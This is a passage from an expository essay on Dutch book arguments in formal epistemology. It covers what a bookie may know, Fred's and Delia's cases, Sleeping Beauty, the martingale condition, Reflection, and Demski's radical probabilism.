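Gallow also asks how Ben came to know that he would learn either "green" or "spherical". His friend told him, but the friend's possible remarks overlap, since both "green or blue" and "green or spherical" allow for Ben's learning that the object is green. The original problem therefore arises again for the friend's remark. A defender could apply the same remedy and have Ben condition on having heard the remark, but Ben would then need credences about everything his friend might have said.

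Lewis avoided these difficulties by considering an ideal subject whose evidence specifies every detail of its experience. If this subject looked at the night sky, it would know exactly how many stars it could see, say 1,157. Gallow replies that a person who has not counted the stars would be irrational to be certain of that number, so a rule for the ideal subject does not apply to that person.

These objections are strongest for perception and memory, where people often can't say exactly what they have learned. They matter less when evidence comes as an explicit message. If Ben reads the word "green" on a card, he can normally be sure of what the card said, and he should condition on having read it.

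The reply does not help defend Jeffrey's rule, which is meant for people who have no proposition that describes exactly what an experience did to their credences. If such a person expects one of several shifts on overlapping propositions, as in the dim room, following the rule can leave them open to a Dutch book, and any plan that avoids the book has to break the rule.

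## What is the bookie allowed to know?

Gallow's bettor paid 0.60 for a ticket on A and later 0.60 for a ticket on not-A, which guaranteed a loss of 0.20, but the bettor did nothing wrong. If the evidence had instead raised the bettor's credence in A to 0.8, a ticket on not-A would have cost only 0.20, and buying both tickets would have guaranteed a gain of 0.20. A bookie could have planned the loss only if he had known whether the evidence would raise or lower the bettor's credence in A.

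Whether a sure loss shows irrationality therefore depends on what the bookie knew. He might have any of four advantages:

- He knows how the bets will turn out.
- He knows what evidence the agent is about to get.
- He knows the agent's update plan.
- He remembers something that the agent has forgotten.

### Outcomes and future evidence

Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, describes Betty, who knows that someone has just tossed a fair coin but cannot see how it landed. She will pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if it landed heads. A bookie who can see the coin, and sells her the ticket only when it shows tails, will always win. But 0.50 is the right price given what Betty knows, so her losses are no criticism of her. The bookie could exploit any other price between 0 and 1 too.

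Knowing what evidence is coming gives the bookie a similar advantage. In another of Mahtani's examples, someone has credence 1/2 at breakfast that a cricket match will be cancelled. Storm clouds gather, and by lunchtime their credence is 3/4. If they sell a ticket on cancellation for 0.50 in the morning and buy one for 0.75 at lunch, they lose 0.25 whether or not the match goes ahead. If that counted as a Dutch book, anyone who ever changed their mind would be incoherent. Mahtani therefore imagines a bookie with a spreadsheet of the agent's current credences. He can refresh it at any time, but he can't see the agent's future credences.

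These cases suggest an *equal-knowledge standard*. A sure loss counts against an agent only if the bookie bases each offer solely on what the agent also knows at the time. Conitzer's *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) applies the standard to the whole process that produces the offers. The game is just as unfair if the bookie has not seen Betty's coin but an accomplice who has seen it stops him from selling the ticket when the coin shows heads.

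An offer can also be evidence. If Betty knows that the bookie approaches her only after tails, she can infer from his offer that the coin landed tails, and she should turn it down. So one way to apply the standard is to imagine telling the agent the bookie's entire strategy at the start. If the offers would then change her credences, the bookie was profiting from her ignorance. If she would learn nothing from them and would still accept a sure loss, she is much harder to excuse.

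### A bookie who can read the agent's mind

Every Dutch book requires the bookie to know the agent's prices, but an agent may not know its own credences exactly. Peter Milne argued in 1991 that this uncertainty exposes some apparently sensible people to a sure loss, and Mahtani gives a simpler example. Charlotte's credence that London is a capital city is exactly 0.75, but she is only 80% sure that this is her credence. A bookie who can read her credences gives her 0.80 for a ticket that pays 1 if her credence about London is 0.75. He knows that it is, so she is certain to lose 0.20. But a rational person need not be certain of every truth about herself, such as her blood group or whether she is in love.

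The equal-knowledge standard excludes this bookie because he knows something that Charlotte does not. Taken literally, it would also exclude the bookie in the simplest Dutch book, against an agent with credence 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, if that agent was unsure of its own credences. But that bookie needs the credences only to find out which bets the agent will accept, since anyone who bought tickets on A and not-A at those prices would lose money. The bookie facing Charlotte also relies on her credence to know that his ticket will win.

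The philosopher R. A. Briggs proposed a test that separates these cases. A set of bets reveals incoherence only if the agent would lose money on it in every possible world, including worlds where the agent has different credences and would not accept the bets. If Charlotte's credence about London had been 0.7, her bet would have earned her 0.80, so it does not reveal incoherence.

Mahtani prefers to hide the meanings of the sentences' non-logical words from the bookie. If the bookie sees that an agent has credence 0.6 in a sentence and 0.5 in its negation, he can still make a Dutch book against that agent, because exactly one of the two sentences is true on any interpretation. But he cannot be sure of beating Charlotte, because for all he knows, "credence" in the sentence he is betting on means half of what we call credence, which would make the sentence false.

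This proposal has trouble with the sentence "there are at least two things", which logicians can write without any subject-specific words. A bookie who knew it was true could exploit someone who doubted it, although such a person seems deluded rather than incoherent. Mahtani responds by denying the bookie any other knowledge that would rule out a logically possible world.

### Is it unfair to know the update plan?

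Lewis's Dutch book for conditionalization requires the bookie to know both the agent's current credences and the credences the agent would adopt in response to each thing it might learn. In Mahtani's example, a science student called Fred has an exciting but unlikely hypothesis. He has credence 0.2 that his experiment will give a positive result, and credence 0.7 in the hypothesis given a positive result. But if the result is positive, he will get carried away and raise his credence in the hypothesis to 0.9. A bookie who knows this can use Lewis's method to take 0.04 from Fred whatever happens. A bookie who could see only Fred's current credences would not know which way to trade.

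Demski, in *Radical Probabilism*, calls this a "major flaw" in the argument. He thinks Dutch book arguments normally require an ignorant bookie, since it is no surprise that someone who knows more than we do can take our money. In his view, the argument shows only that if you know how you will update, you should conditionalize, or use Jeffrey's rule if your evidence is uncertain. But often you do not know how you will update. You may have decided that if you saw little green men get out of a UFO in your yard, you would conclude that you were hallucinating, yet have no idea what you would think if you saw a convincing proof that P = NP (that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve).

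Demski presents part of his case as a dialogue between a fictional Richard Jeffrey and a defender of conditionalization. The defender objects that some mechanism in the brain must produce every update, so updates are predictable. The fictional Jeffrey answers that what matters is whether the agent knows what the update will be. Demski adds that even an agent that knows its own mechanism may be unable to anticipate the result of a long computation before finishing it. For this reason, some theories of such agents also limit the bookie's computing power.

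Defenders of Lewis's argument can reply that it was always about plans. *Dutch Strategy Theorems for Conditionalization and Superconditionalization* (2018) states the theorem for an agent's present credences together with its updating rule. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) likewise presents Lewis's result as applying to agents that follow an update rule. If the agent knows its own rule, a bookie who also knows it has no advantage, and the argument meets the equal-knowledge standard.

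This reply is right but incomplete, because an agent can follow a rule without knowing that it does. The mathematics needs only the agent's credences and rule, so it is the same whether or not the agent knows. But the agent's knowledge matters when we infer from the loss that the agent is irrational. Demski has therefore found a limit on the argument, not a mistake in it. The argument applies to agents that can predict their own updates, so it does not show that *every* agent must conditionalize.

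*The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (Childers, Majer and Milne 2021) reports Bas van Fraassen's point that diachronic Dutch books require an agent to announce its updating strategy, so an agent can avoid them by announcing none. An agent might announce nothing because it has no strategy, which leaves the bookie nothing to find out. Or it might keep its strategy secret. Secrecy protects its money, but if the strategy departs from conditionalization, the agent still puts two conflicting prices on the same conditional bet, whether or not the bookie knows.

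Childers and colleagues model science as a network of laboratories that share results. They suggest that well-behaved laboratories could announce their updating strategies in advance, or inherit them by convention. They prove that a laboratory that does so is open to a Dutch book unless it conditionalizes. But the theorem gives a laboratory no reason to announce its strategy.

A bookie who knows an agent's update plan can also sometimes work out what evidence is coming. Mahtani asks what it means to list Fred's credence "after a positive result" if the result will be negative. If the spreadsheet has entries only for what Fred will actually learn, the bookie can read off the result before the experiment. Listing what Fred *would* believe if the result were positive seems better, but Mahtani warns that this might also give the bookie too much information.

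### Who knows how Fred will react?

Fred's case comes out differently depending on who can foresee his reaction.

Fred and the bookie both know that Fred plans to adopt a credence of 0.9 after a positive result, and Fred can calculate the loss of 0.04 as easily as the bookie can. The bookie needs no secret information to profit, because the profit comes from the conflict between Fred's present price of 0.70 for the conditional bet and his planned price of 0.90.

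Sometimes neither Fred nor the bookie can predict how Fred will respond to a positive result. He might get carried away and adopt a credence of 0.9 in the hypothesis, or lose his nerve and adopt 0.5. Before the experiment, the bookie buys a bet on the hypothesis from him for 0.70, with a refund if the result is negative. After a positive result, the bookie can sell the bet back at a profit of 0.20 if Fred has gone to 0.9, but at a loss of 0.20 if he has gone to 0.5. Fred will violate conditionalization either way, but the bookie has no sure profit.

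*Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) notes that every price in an ordinary Dutch book is set at the start, when all the bets are made. An ordinary Dutch book therefore also doesn't determine what Fred should believe after a positive result. Updates that nobody can predict may be subject to other constraints, but Lewis's Dutch book does not establish them.

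**Only the bookie can.** Fred sincerely expects to conditionalize and end up at 0.7. The bookie has watched him through many experiments and knows that he will end up at 0.9. He offers the same trades as before. They include a ticket, which Fred buys for 0.04, that pays 0.20 if the result is positive. Fred expects to sell and buy back the bet on his hypothesis at the same price, so the package looks exactly fair to him:

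| | Positive result | Negative result | Average, by Fred's credences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Fred expects to gain | +0.16 | −0.04 | 0 |
| What he actually gains | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

The bookie can exploit Fred with the same method every time, because he does not need to know whether the hypothesis is true or how the experiment will turn out. A hundred experiments with these figures would cost Fred 4. An auditor has the same advantage over an AI system if they can run copies of it and see how it will update before the system itself has that information.

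But the loss does not prove that Fred is incoherent. His credences obey the axioms and he intends to conditionalize, so his credences and his plan do not conflict. He has made a factual mistake about how he will behave. He may also be irrational in overestimating the support for his hypothesis, but the bookie's profit does not show this, because it would be the same if 0.9 were the sensible response to the result and 0.7 were too cautious.

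If the bookie told Fred that he expected to sell the bet back at 0.90, Fred would learn something about himself. He could then correct his reaction, and the book would fail. If Fred instead decided to keep the 0.9 without changing his present credences, he would have the conflicting plan that both sides know about, and the loss would count against him.

### Can an agent reasonably lose to an equally ignorant bookie?

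The equal-knowledge standard excludes unfair bookies, but some reasonable people can still lose to a bookie who meets it. Mahtani describes Delia, who at the start of an evening is 70% sure that kebabs are healthy. Delia thinks there is a 20% chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and 90% sure that they are healthy. She would not regard her later confidence as evidence about kebabs, so her present credence that they are healthy, given that she will be 90% sure, is still 0.7.

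Delia's numbers are the same as Fred's, and a bookie can make the same book against her. He bets on her credence at ten o'clock instead of the result of Fred's experiment, and she loses 0.04 whether or not she gets drunk. He does not know in advance what she will do, but finds out at ten o'clock by looking at her credence. Yet Delia seems sensible. Like Maher's drinker, she does not plan to respond to evidence in this way and only fears that her judgement will fail.

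If the meanings of the sentences are hidden from the bookie, as Mahtani proposes, he cannot guarantee a profit from Delia. He can see when her credence reaches 0.9, but his earlier bets depend on a sentence about her credence, and he does not know what that sentence means. He therefore cannot be sure that those bets will take effect exactly when he makes his last offer. Delia gains 0.06 if her credence reaches 0.9, the sentence turns out to be false, and "kebabs are healthy" turns out to be true. The bookie can still guarantee a profit from Fred, because those trades depend only on whether a certain sentence is true and whether Fred learns it, and Fred learns it exactly when it is true, whatever it means.

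They are harder to tell apart with Briggs's test. If the test covers all possible worlds in the ordinary sense, Fred passes too, because the three bets he accepts when the result is positive would earn him 0.06 in a world where the result is negative but the hypothesis is true. Briggs uses a narrower sense of "possible world", on which whatever evidence the agent gains is true. Mahtani argues that this draws the line between coherent and incoherent agents in the wrong place.

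Mahtani's test gives the right verdict on Delia, but arguably for the wrong reason. It clears her because the bets mention her credence, but she seems excusable because she does not endorse the change. If Fred dreads his own excitement as much as Delia dreads the drink, he seems no more irrational than she is, yet the bookie can still guarantee him a loss on every interpretation. Mahtani does not claim to have settled Fred's case, and she leaves open whether a bookie should have access to an agent's future responses at all.

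David Christensen raised a more general doubt in *Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs* (1991), arguing that a bookie can make a Dutch book against two people who merely disagree. Suppose a wife has credence 0.6 that it will rain, her husband has credence 0.5 that it will not, and they share a bank account. A bookie sells her a ticket on rain for 0.60 and him a ticket on dry weather for 0.50. The couple spend 1.10 and get back 1 whatever the weather. The bookie needed to know only their prices, and nothing about the weather. Yet nobody would conclude that married people must agree on every forecast. Christensen asks why a person's credences on two different days should agree either, if the only argument is that a bookie can profit from the difference.

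The reply that an agent's plan already conflicts with its present credences holds for Fred when he knows and endorses his plan, but not for Delia, who disagrees with her later self much as the wife disagrees with her husband.

### What the agent forgets

Conditionalization never lowers a credence of 1, so it seems to forbid forgetting. Mahtani adapts an example from William Talbott about someone who is eating meatballs for dinner and is certain of it. A year later, the person has forgotten the meal and has credence 0.1 in having eaten meatballs that night. At dinner, a bookie could charge this person 1.00 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the meal is meatballs. He could then buy the ticket back a year later for 0.10, making a profit of 0.90.

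The bookie had no advantage at dinner, because anyone can foresee that they will forget an ordinary meal. He gains one a year later because he remembers the meal and the diner does not. If he showed the diner the receipt for the original ticket, the diner would realise that they had once been certain of the meatballs, and would want close to 1.00 for the ticket. The equal-knowledge standard therefore has to apply at the time of each offer, not only at the start.

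Mahtani suggests restricting the rule itself in a similar way, so that conditionalization governs only what an agent would believe after gaining some evidence *and losing none*. A bookie testing for incoherence would then have access only to responses of that kind, and the diner's forgetfulness would not count as a violation.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have studied memory loss most closely in the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

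*Halfers* answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Each side has tried to settle the dispute by making a Dutch book against the other.

Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch book against thirders to show that a bookie must not rely on information the agent lacks. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands heads. On Monday, she pays 20 for a ticket that pays 30 if it landed tails, which is a fair price for someone with credence 2/3 in tails. She has spent 35 and will get back 30. But as Conitzer explains, the bookie has to know that it is Monday, which Beauty does not. A bookie who did not know the day either might sell her the second ticket on both days. If the coin landed tails, she would then gain 5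 instead of losing 5.

Beauty would not buy the second ticket either if she knew that the bookie offered it only on Mondays. She would infer from the offer that it was Monday, so her credence in tails would drop to 1/2, and 20 would be too much to pay.

Hitchcock's book against halfers requires no information that Beauty lacks. On Sunday, she pays 15 for a ticket that pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a ticket that pays 20 if it landed heads. After heads she has spent 25 and gets back 20, and after tails she has spent 35 and gets back 30, so she loses 5 either way. The bookie can go to sleep when she does and take the same drug, because he makes the same offer at every awakening.

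*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) argues that a sensible Beauty would not accept Hitchcock's bets, because a person who keeps making even bets of a fixed size on a fair coin will eventually go bankrupt. Abramowitz's Beauty cares about the long-run growth of her wealth, so she judges a bet by how much each outcome would multiply her wealth, weighted by her credences. Abramowitz keeps the equal-knowledge standard by requiring the experimenter to fix the bet before the experiment starts and offer the same bet at every awakening.

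Abramowitz proves that a thirder who bets in this way is safe from a sure loss. If she accepts both the Sunday bet and the waking bet, the product of her final wealth after heads and her final wealth after tails must exceed the square of her starting wealth, so she cannot lose in both cases. Abramowitz also constructs bets that a halfer would accept even though they shrink her wealth very slightly after heads and by about a ninth after tails. The equal-knowledge version of the argument against halfers therefore does not depend on Hitchcock's assumption about how Beauty values money.

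### A book with no secrets

Halfers have another defence, which depends on how Beauty makes decisions. An agent who follows *causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would bring about, while one who follows *evidential decision theory* judges it by what she should expect given that she performs it. If Beauty is a halfer who follows the evidential theory, she treats buying Hitchcock's waking ticket now as a sign that she buys it at every awakening. She would then lose 20 after tails and gain only 10 after heads, so she refuses. Briggs proved that such halfers are safe from Dutch books, as are thirders who follow causal decision theory, but the proof assumes that Beauty has the same information every time she wakes.

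Conitzer constructed a Dutch book for a case where Beauty's information varies. She now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and again forgets Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday, the bookie sells Beauty a ticket for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a ticket for 24 that pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

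| | Tuesday's room is grey | Tuesday's room is the opposite colour |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket, bought for 20 | +22 | −20 |
| Tickets bought in white and black rooms, for 24 each | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Net result | −2 | −2 |

If Beauty wakes in a white room, three possibilities are equally likely: it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be grey, it is Monday and Tuesday's room will be black, or it is Tuesday and Monday's room was black. Her credence in "opposite colour" is therefore 2/3, and Conitzer argues that halfers and thirders should agree on this. The ticket is worth 2/3 × 33 = 22 on average, so a causal decision theorist will not pay 24 for it.

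An evidential decision theorist will buy the ticket, completing the Dutch book against herself. The white and black rooms differ only in colour, so if she buys in one, she can expect to buy in the other. If Tuesday's room is the opposite colour, she buys twice and gains 18. If it is grey, she buys once and loses 24. Her expected gain from buying is therefore 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4.

Conitzer traces the agent's mistake to a biased sample. In a white room, she considers what would happen if she also bought the bet in a black room. But being in a white room rules out the sequence of black then grey, the only one in which buying in a black room loses money, so the bet looks better to her than it is.

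The bookie in this case needs to know only the colour of the room, which Beauty can also see. He could explain his whole strategy on Sunday and she would still lose, because she learns nothing new from his offers. Conitzer considers this the best reason to think that her loss indicates some irrationality. But the Dutch book does not show that her credences are wrong, since halfers and thirders have the same credences here and a causal decision theorist with those credences avoids the loss. A fair Dutch book can therefore show that something is wrong with an agent without showing that the fault is in how it revises its beliefs.

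An evidential decision theorist could escape the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. That would make sense if, for example, separate parts of her brain handled the two colours. But Conitzer needs only one case in which the book works, so he can specify that a neurological examination has shown that the colour doesn't affect how she decides.

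The book does not depend on memory loss either. Conitzer describes a version with two Beauties, one in the white room and one in the black, who think alike and share a bank account but cannot communicate. Two bookies also share an account, and each accompanies one Beauty, so neither Beauty faces a better-informed opponent. If the Beauties are evidential decision theorists, they lose 2 between them. Conitzer is more cautious about calling this pair irrational, because in well-known cases from game theory, rational people with different preferences do badly together. The two Beauties want the same thing, so their loss is harder to excuse this way. But Christensen's husband and wife may also want the same thing, and their joint loss shows only that they disagree about the weather.

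## What constrains updates that nobody can predict?

Lewis's Dutch book argument applies only to an agent that can foresee how it will update. Richard Jeffrey thought that sensible people often change their minds in ways they could not have foreseen, and he called his view *radical probabilism*. It still requires credences to obey the axioms of probability at any one time, but it does not require a change of belief to start from an observation, make the agent certain of anything, or leave conditional credences fixed.

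Demski's *Radical Probabilism* calls a change in belief that breaks rigidity a *fluid update*. If an agent plans such an update, a bookie who knows the plan can exploit the agent. But if nobody could have predicted the update, almost any single change is permissible, except raising a credence from 0.

Demski compares this to living with a roommate who conditionalizes perfectly. Her opinions shift from day to day, and sometimes she can tell you why. For example, she no longer wants a cat because she saw a hairball in a neighbour's flat. You could never list everything she has observed, but you can still judge whether her opinions are reasonable. Jeffrey thinks we are in much the same position with our own beliefs, but he doesn't assume that they come from a hidden list of observations learned with certainty.

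### Changing one's mind by calculating

Demski admits that this view would interest him little if it applied only to unclear perceptions, such as things seen in dim light or voices half heard. He cares about it because agents also change their minds by thinking for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. An agent can calculate whether this digit is a 7 without observing anything new about the world.

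The probability axioms don't allow an agent to be unsure of the digit before calculating it. If the digit is a 7, that is a truth of arithmetic, so it follows logically from "1 + 1 = 2". A coherent agent can't be less sure of a conclusion than of a premise that implies it, so it must already be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. A real agent would start out about 10% sure that the digit is a 7 and move to 0% or 100% when it finished the calculation. It might also stop a calculation early, for example after a quick test that leaves it 99% sure that some large number is prime. It usually can't predict its final probability without doing the calculation first.

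### The price of tomorrow's opinion

An agent that cannot predict its next credence can still have an expectation of it. The *martingale condition* requires its present credence to equal that expectation:

P_today(A) = the expected value, today, of P_tomorrow(A)

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in A, and thinks it equally likely that its credence tomorrow will be 0.5 or 0.9. Its expected credence is then 0.7, which breaks the condition. A bookie can make three trades:

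1. Today he buys from the agent, for 0.50, a ticket that pays 1 if A is true.
2. Today he also sells it, for 0.70, a contract that pays out tomorrow an amount equal to the agent's credence in A at that time.
3. Tomorrow he sells the ticket back to the agent at its new price.

| | Credence stays at 0.5 | Credence rises to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on A, sold today | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Contract, bought today for 0.70 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
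| Ticket on A, bought back tomorrow | −0.50 | −0.90 |
| Net result | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The contract pays exactly what the agent needs to buy back the ticket, so the agent loses the difference between 0.70 and 0.50 whether or not A is true. If the agent had expected its credence to fall, the bookie would have reversed the trades. He doesn't need to know which way the agent's credence will move, or why, so Demski's complaint that Lewis's bookie has to know the agent's update plan does not apply to him.

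Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, derives the condition from the theory of arbitrage, or trading for a riskless profit. Suppose that tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2, but today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, spend $2 of the proceeds on two apples, and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow the apples will sell for more than the orange costs. Such trades are ruled out only if today's prices are a suitable mixture of tomorrow's possible prices.

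Skyrms then considers two tickets. One pays 1 if the agent's credence in A tomorrow is 0.9, and the other pays 1 if its credence is 0.9 *and* A is true. If the credence does turn out to be 0.9, the first ticket will be worth 1 tomorrow and the second 0.90. Otherwise both will be worthless. Since the second will be worth 0.9 times as much as the first in either case, it should cost 0.9 times as much today. Dividing one price by the other gives a conditional credence:

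P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = 0.9) = 0.9

This is an instance of the *Reflection principle*, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. An agent's present credence in A, conditional on its future credence in A being r, should be r for every value of r that it considers possible. Averaging over these values gives the martingale condition.

The martingale condition for A does not imply Reflection. Suppose your credence in A is 0.5, and you expect a hypnotist to toss a fair coin tonight and set your credence to 0.2 or 0.8 depending on how it lands. Your expected future credence is 0.5, so the martingale condition holds. But the coin has nothing to do with A, so your current credence in A, given that it will be 0.8 tomorrow, is 0.5, while Reflection requires 0.8.

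Jeffrey's rule and the martingale condition are also separate requirements. A shopkeeper who expected every glance to raise her credence in green could follow Jeffrey's rule but would violate the martingale condition. Conversely, Skyrms points out that an agent can satisfy the martingale condition without updating on any partition coarser than the full list of possibilities.

### Expecting to be wrong

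Most philosophers reject Reflection as a general rule because people sometimes have good reason to distrust their future opinions. For example, Delia is 70% sure that kebabs are healthy, but she thinks there is a 20% chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and 90% sure. If she stays at 70% when sober, her expected credence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. This exceeds her present credence by 0.04, the same amount the bookie took from her. She would be foolish to raise her credence to 0.74 now because of what drink might do to her.

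Forgetting works in the other direction. If the diner is certain of eating meatballs but thinks there is a 50% chance that they will forget the meal within a year and their credence will drop to 0.1, their expected credence a year from now is 0.55. The martingale condition would require them to lower their current credence to 0.55, even while they are eating the meatballs.

Misleading evidence can also break Reflection, but only if the agent will fail to allow for it. Suppose a disease is 80% likely if your test is positive and impossible if it is negative. Tomorrow you will read the result and treat your reading as certain. Today you think that if you read "positive", there is a 10% chance that you will have misread it. You therefore expect to be 80% sure of the disease after reading "positive". But your present credence in the disease, given that you will be 80% sure, is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.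 If you were going to allow for misreadings tomorrow, you would move to 72% and satisfy Reflection.

### Briggs's test and Mahtani's objection

Van Fraassen's Dutch book for Reflection closely resembles Lewis's for conditionalization, so if the first argument fails, the second might have to be rejected too. Briggs tried to distinguish them with the *suppositional test*, which requires the accepted bets to lose money even in worlds where the agent has different credences.

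Delia passes the test. The bookie buys a bet on kebabs from her for 0.70, which is off unless she reaches 90%, and sells her a bet for 0.04 that pays 0.20 if she does. If she reaches 90%, he also sells her a bet on kebabs for 0.90. If she stays sober, she accepts only the first two bets. In a world where she got drunk and kebabs were unhealthy, those two bets would have earned her 0.70 + 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.86. Briggs concludes that she doubts herself but is not incoherent. An agent that violates conditionalization cannot avoid the charge of incoherence this way, because Briggs counts only worlds where the agent's evidence is true.

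Mahtani, in *Diachronic Dutch Books* (2012), uses that last assumption to argue against the test. Suppose that at ten o'clock someone offers Delia a bet on kebabs, and her answer shows her what her credence is. Her credence is now part of her evidence, so the test no longer covers worlds where it is different. If she is sober, this excludes the worlds where she is drunk, and she loses 0.04 in every remaining world. The test now classifies her as incoherent, although the only change is that she has learned what her credence is.

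Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, on the ground that a coherent agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Mahtani thinks this requirement is too strong. She imagines someone watching a chess game who learns from a reliable chess master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator knows the rules and could work out which player it is. If the spectator runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, she may be confident in her reasoning without being certain of it. By Briggs's standard, she is incoherent, and so is anyone who thinks they might miscalculate. That is a bad result for a theory meant to cover agents that learn by calculating. Mahtani concludes that the arguments for conditionalization and for Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

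### Rescorla's reply

Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, thinks they can be separated in another way. Van Fraassen's bookie has to make his last offer exactly when the agent's credence reaches r. If he can misjudge when that happens, the loss is not certain. Suppose Delia gets drunk and her credence reaches 90%, but the bookie thinks she is sober and leaves without making the offer. She then keeps the first two bets and gains 0.86 if kebabs are unhealthy.

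Rescorla denies that Delia must know her own credence, so he rejects the reply that it is only fair to let the bookie know it too. Few people could tell a credence of 0.9 from one of 0.9001, and a defence lawyer may persuade himself that he believes in a client whom he privately thinks guilty. Even if Delia is right about her credence, she cannot rule out that she is wrong, so from her point of view the loss is not guaranteed. Rescorla compares this with betting against "Hesperus is Phosphorus". Both are names for Venus, so the bet loses in every world that is really possible, but someone who does not know that the names refer to the same planet has not accepted a *sure* loss.

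He supports this with a theorem about cases where the agent and the bookie both become certain of the same proposition, which may be false. In these cases, a coherent agent that conditionalizes is safe from a sure loss even if it violates Reflection, but a bookie can guarantee a profit from an agent that follows any other update rule. But the safe agent can end up in a strange position. If Delia conditionalized on "my credence is now 0.9", she would adopt a credence of 0.7 while being certain that it was 0.9.

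Rescorla also rejects Mahtani's own proposal that a genuine Dutch book must cause a loss under every reinterpretation of the non-logical words in the sentences. He objects that people bet on propositions, not on strings of words that might have meant something else.

His reply works well for people, whose credences are hard to read. It gives less protection to an agent that publishes its prices, because the bookie can see when to make the last offer. His theorem also covers only agents that become certain of something. Rescorla leaves open how agents that violate Reflection fare when their memory fails or when their evidence is uncertain, which is the case Jeffrey's view was designed for.

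### Which changes must an agent trust?

Demski thinks a radical probabilist should trust some changes in their beliefs but not others. Suppose you could either think hard about a question overnight or take a psychedelic pill that rearranges your opinions. You expect thinking to improve your credences, so the martingale condition should hold for the credences you might reach that way, but it need not hold for those you might have after the pill. You also have no reason to trust what you would conclude by thinking hard after taking the pill, since you would be reasoning from the opinions it gave you.

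You can also trust other people's credences. If you think a friend knows more about wine than you do, your credence that a bottle is corked, given that hers is 0.9, should be 0.9. But two people can be coherent without trusting each other at all.

This protects the martingale condition from the counterexamples, but the condition then cannot help an agent decide which processes to trust, because trusting a process in this sense more or less means satisfying Reflection with respect to it. Demski concedes that people cannot specify exactly what counts as a good continuation of their own thinking. The condition can still expose a conflict, as when someone trusts their own research and expects another week of it to make them more confident in their theory, but is not already more confident now.

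Critics have complained that Jeffrey cannot both treat probabilities as subjective and regard some probability judgements as better than others. Zynda (2006) defends him against this charge in *Radical Probabilism Revisited*. Trust is at least a partial answer, because an agent can regard its later judgements as better than its present ones without supposing that there is a single correct probability.

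### Changing one's mind for ever

A long series of updates can look unreasonable even if each one is permissible. Suppose an agent's credence in A keeps falling to 0.40 and rising to 0.60. A bookie can buy a ticket on A from the agent each time its credence falls to 0.40 and sell it back at 0.60. He makes 0.20 on every cycle, whether or not A is true.

The bookie has to risk money because he does not know that the swings will continue, so this is not a Dutch book in the usual sense. If the agent's credence falls to 0.40 and then to 0, the bookie is left with a worthless ticket.

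Skyrms reaches a similar conclusion without such a gamble. If an agent's successive credences satisfy the martingale condition, a standard theorem implies that they converge with probability 1. The theorem relies on the addition rule for infinite lists of propositions, which Skyrms justifies by allowing infinitely many bets. Sandy Zabell recovered a version that needs only finitely many bets at each time. But the probability in the theorem is the agent's own, so the agent must be certain that its credences will converge, and it may be wrong.

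Demski describes a case of this kind. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is biased, and thinks it equally likely that the chance of heads is 60% or 40%. Each head multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by 3/2, and each tail multiplies them by 2/3, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been. If the coin is fair, then with probability 1 the numbers of heads and tails will be equal infinitely often. Each time they are, the agent's credence in the first hypothesis returns to 50%, and the next toss moves it to 60% or 40%. The agent therefore never settles on either hypothesis, even though it always conditionalizes correctly.

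A defender of conditionalization can say that the agent should have considered the possibility that the coin was fair. Demski replies with a coin that lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, then heads 125 times, and so on, with each run five times as long as the one before. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), works for a coin of any fixed bias. For Demski's coin, its estimates at the ends of the first four runs are 86%, 19%, 83% and 17%, and they keep swinging. The agent could add a hypothesis for this coin too, but no agent can have a hypothesis for everything. For example, two players of rock-paper-scissors cannot both predict each other's moves perfectly.

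Demski therefore wants the agent to watch for exploitable patterns in its own credences, even when it has no hypothesis that explains them. If its credence in a claim has always returned to 50%, the agent should stop moving it so far from there. A poorly calibrated agent can also be exploited. Suppose that 90% of the things to which an agent gives 80% credence turn out to be true. The agent will sell a bookie tickets that pay 1 if these things are true for 0.85 each, and the bookie will make 0.05 per ticket on average. But he loses 0.85 on one ticket in ten. Anyone who wants Dutch books to establish convergence or calibration in the actual world, and not just in the agent's own opinion, has to allow bookies who can lose.

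### Two forecasters and a sceptic

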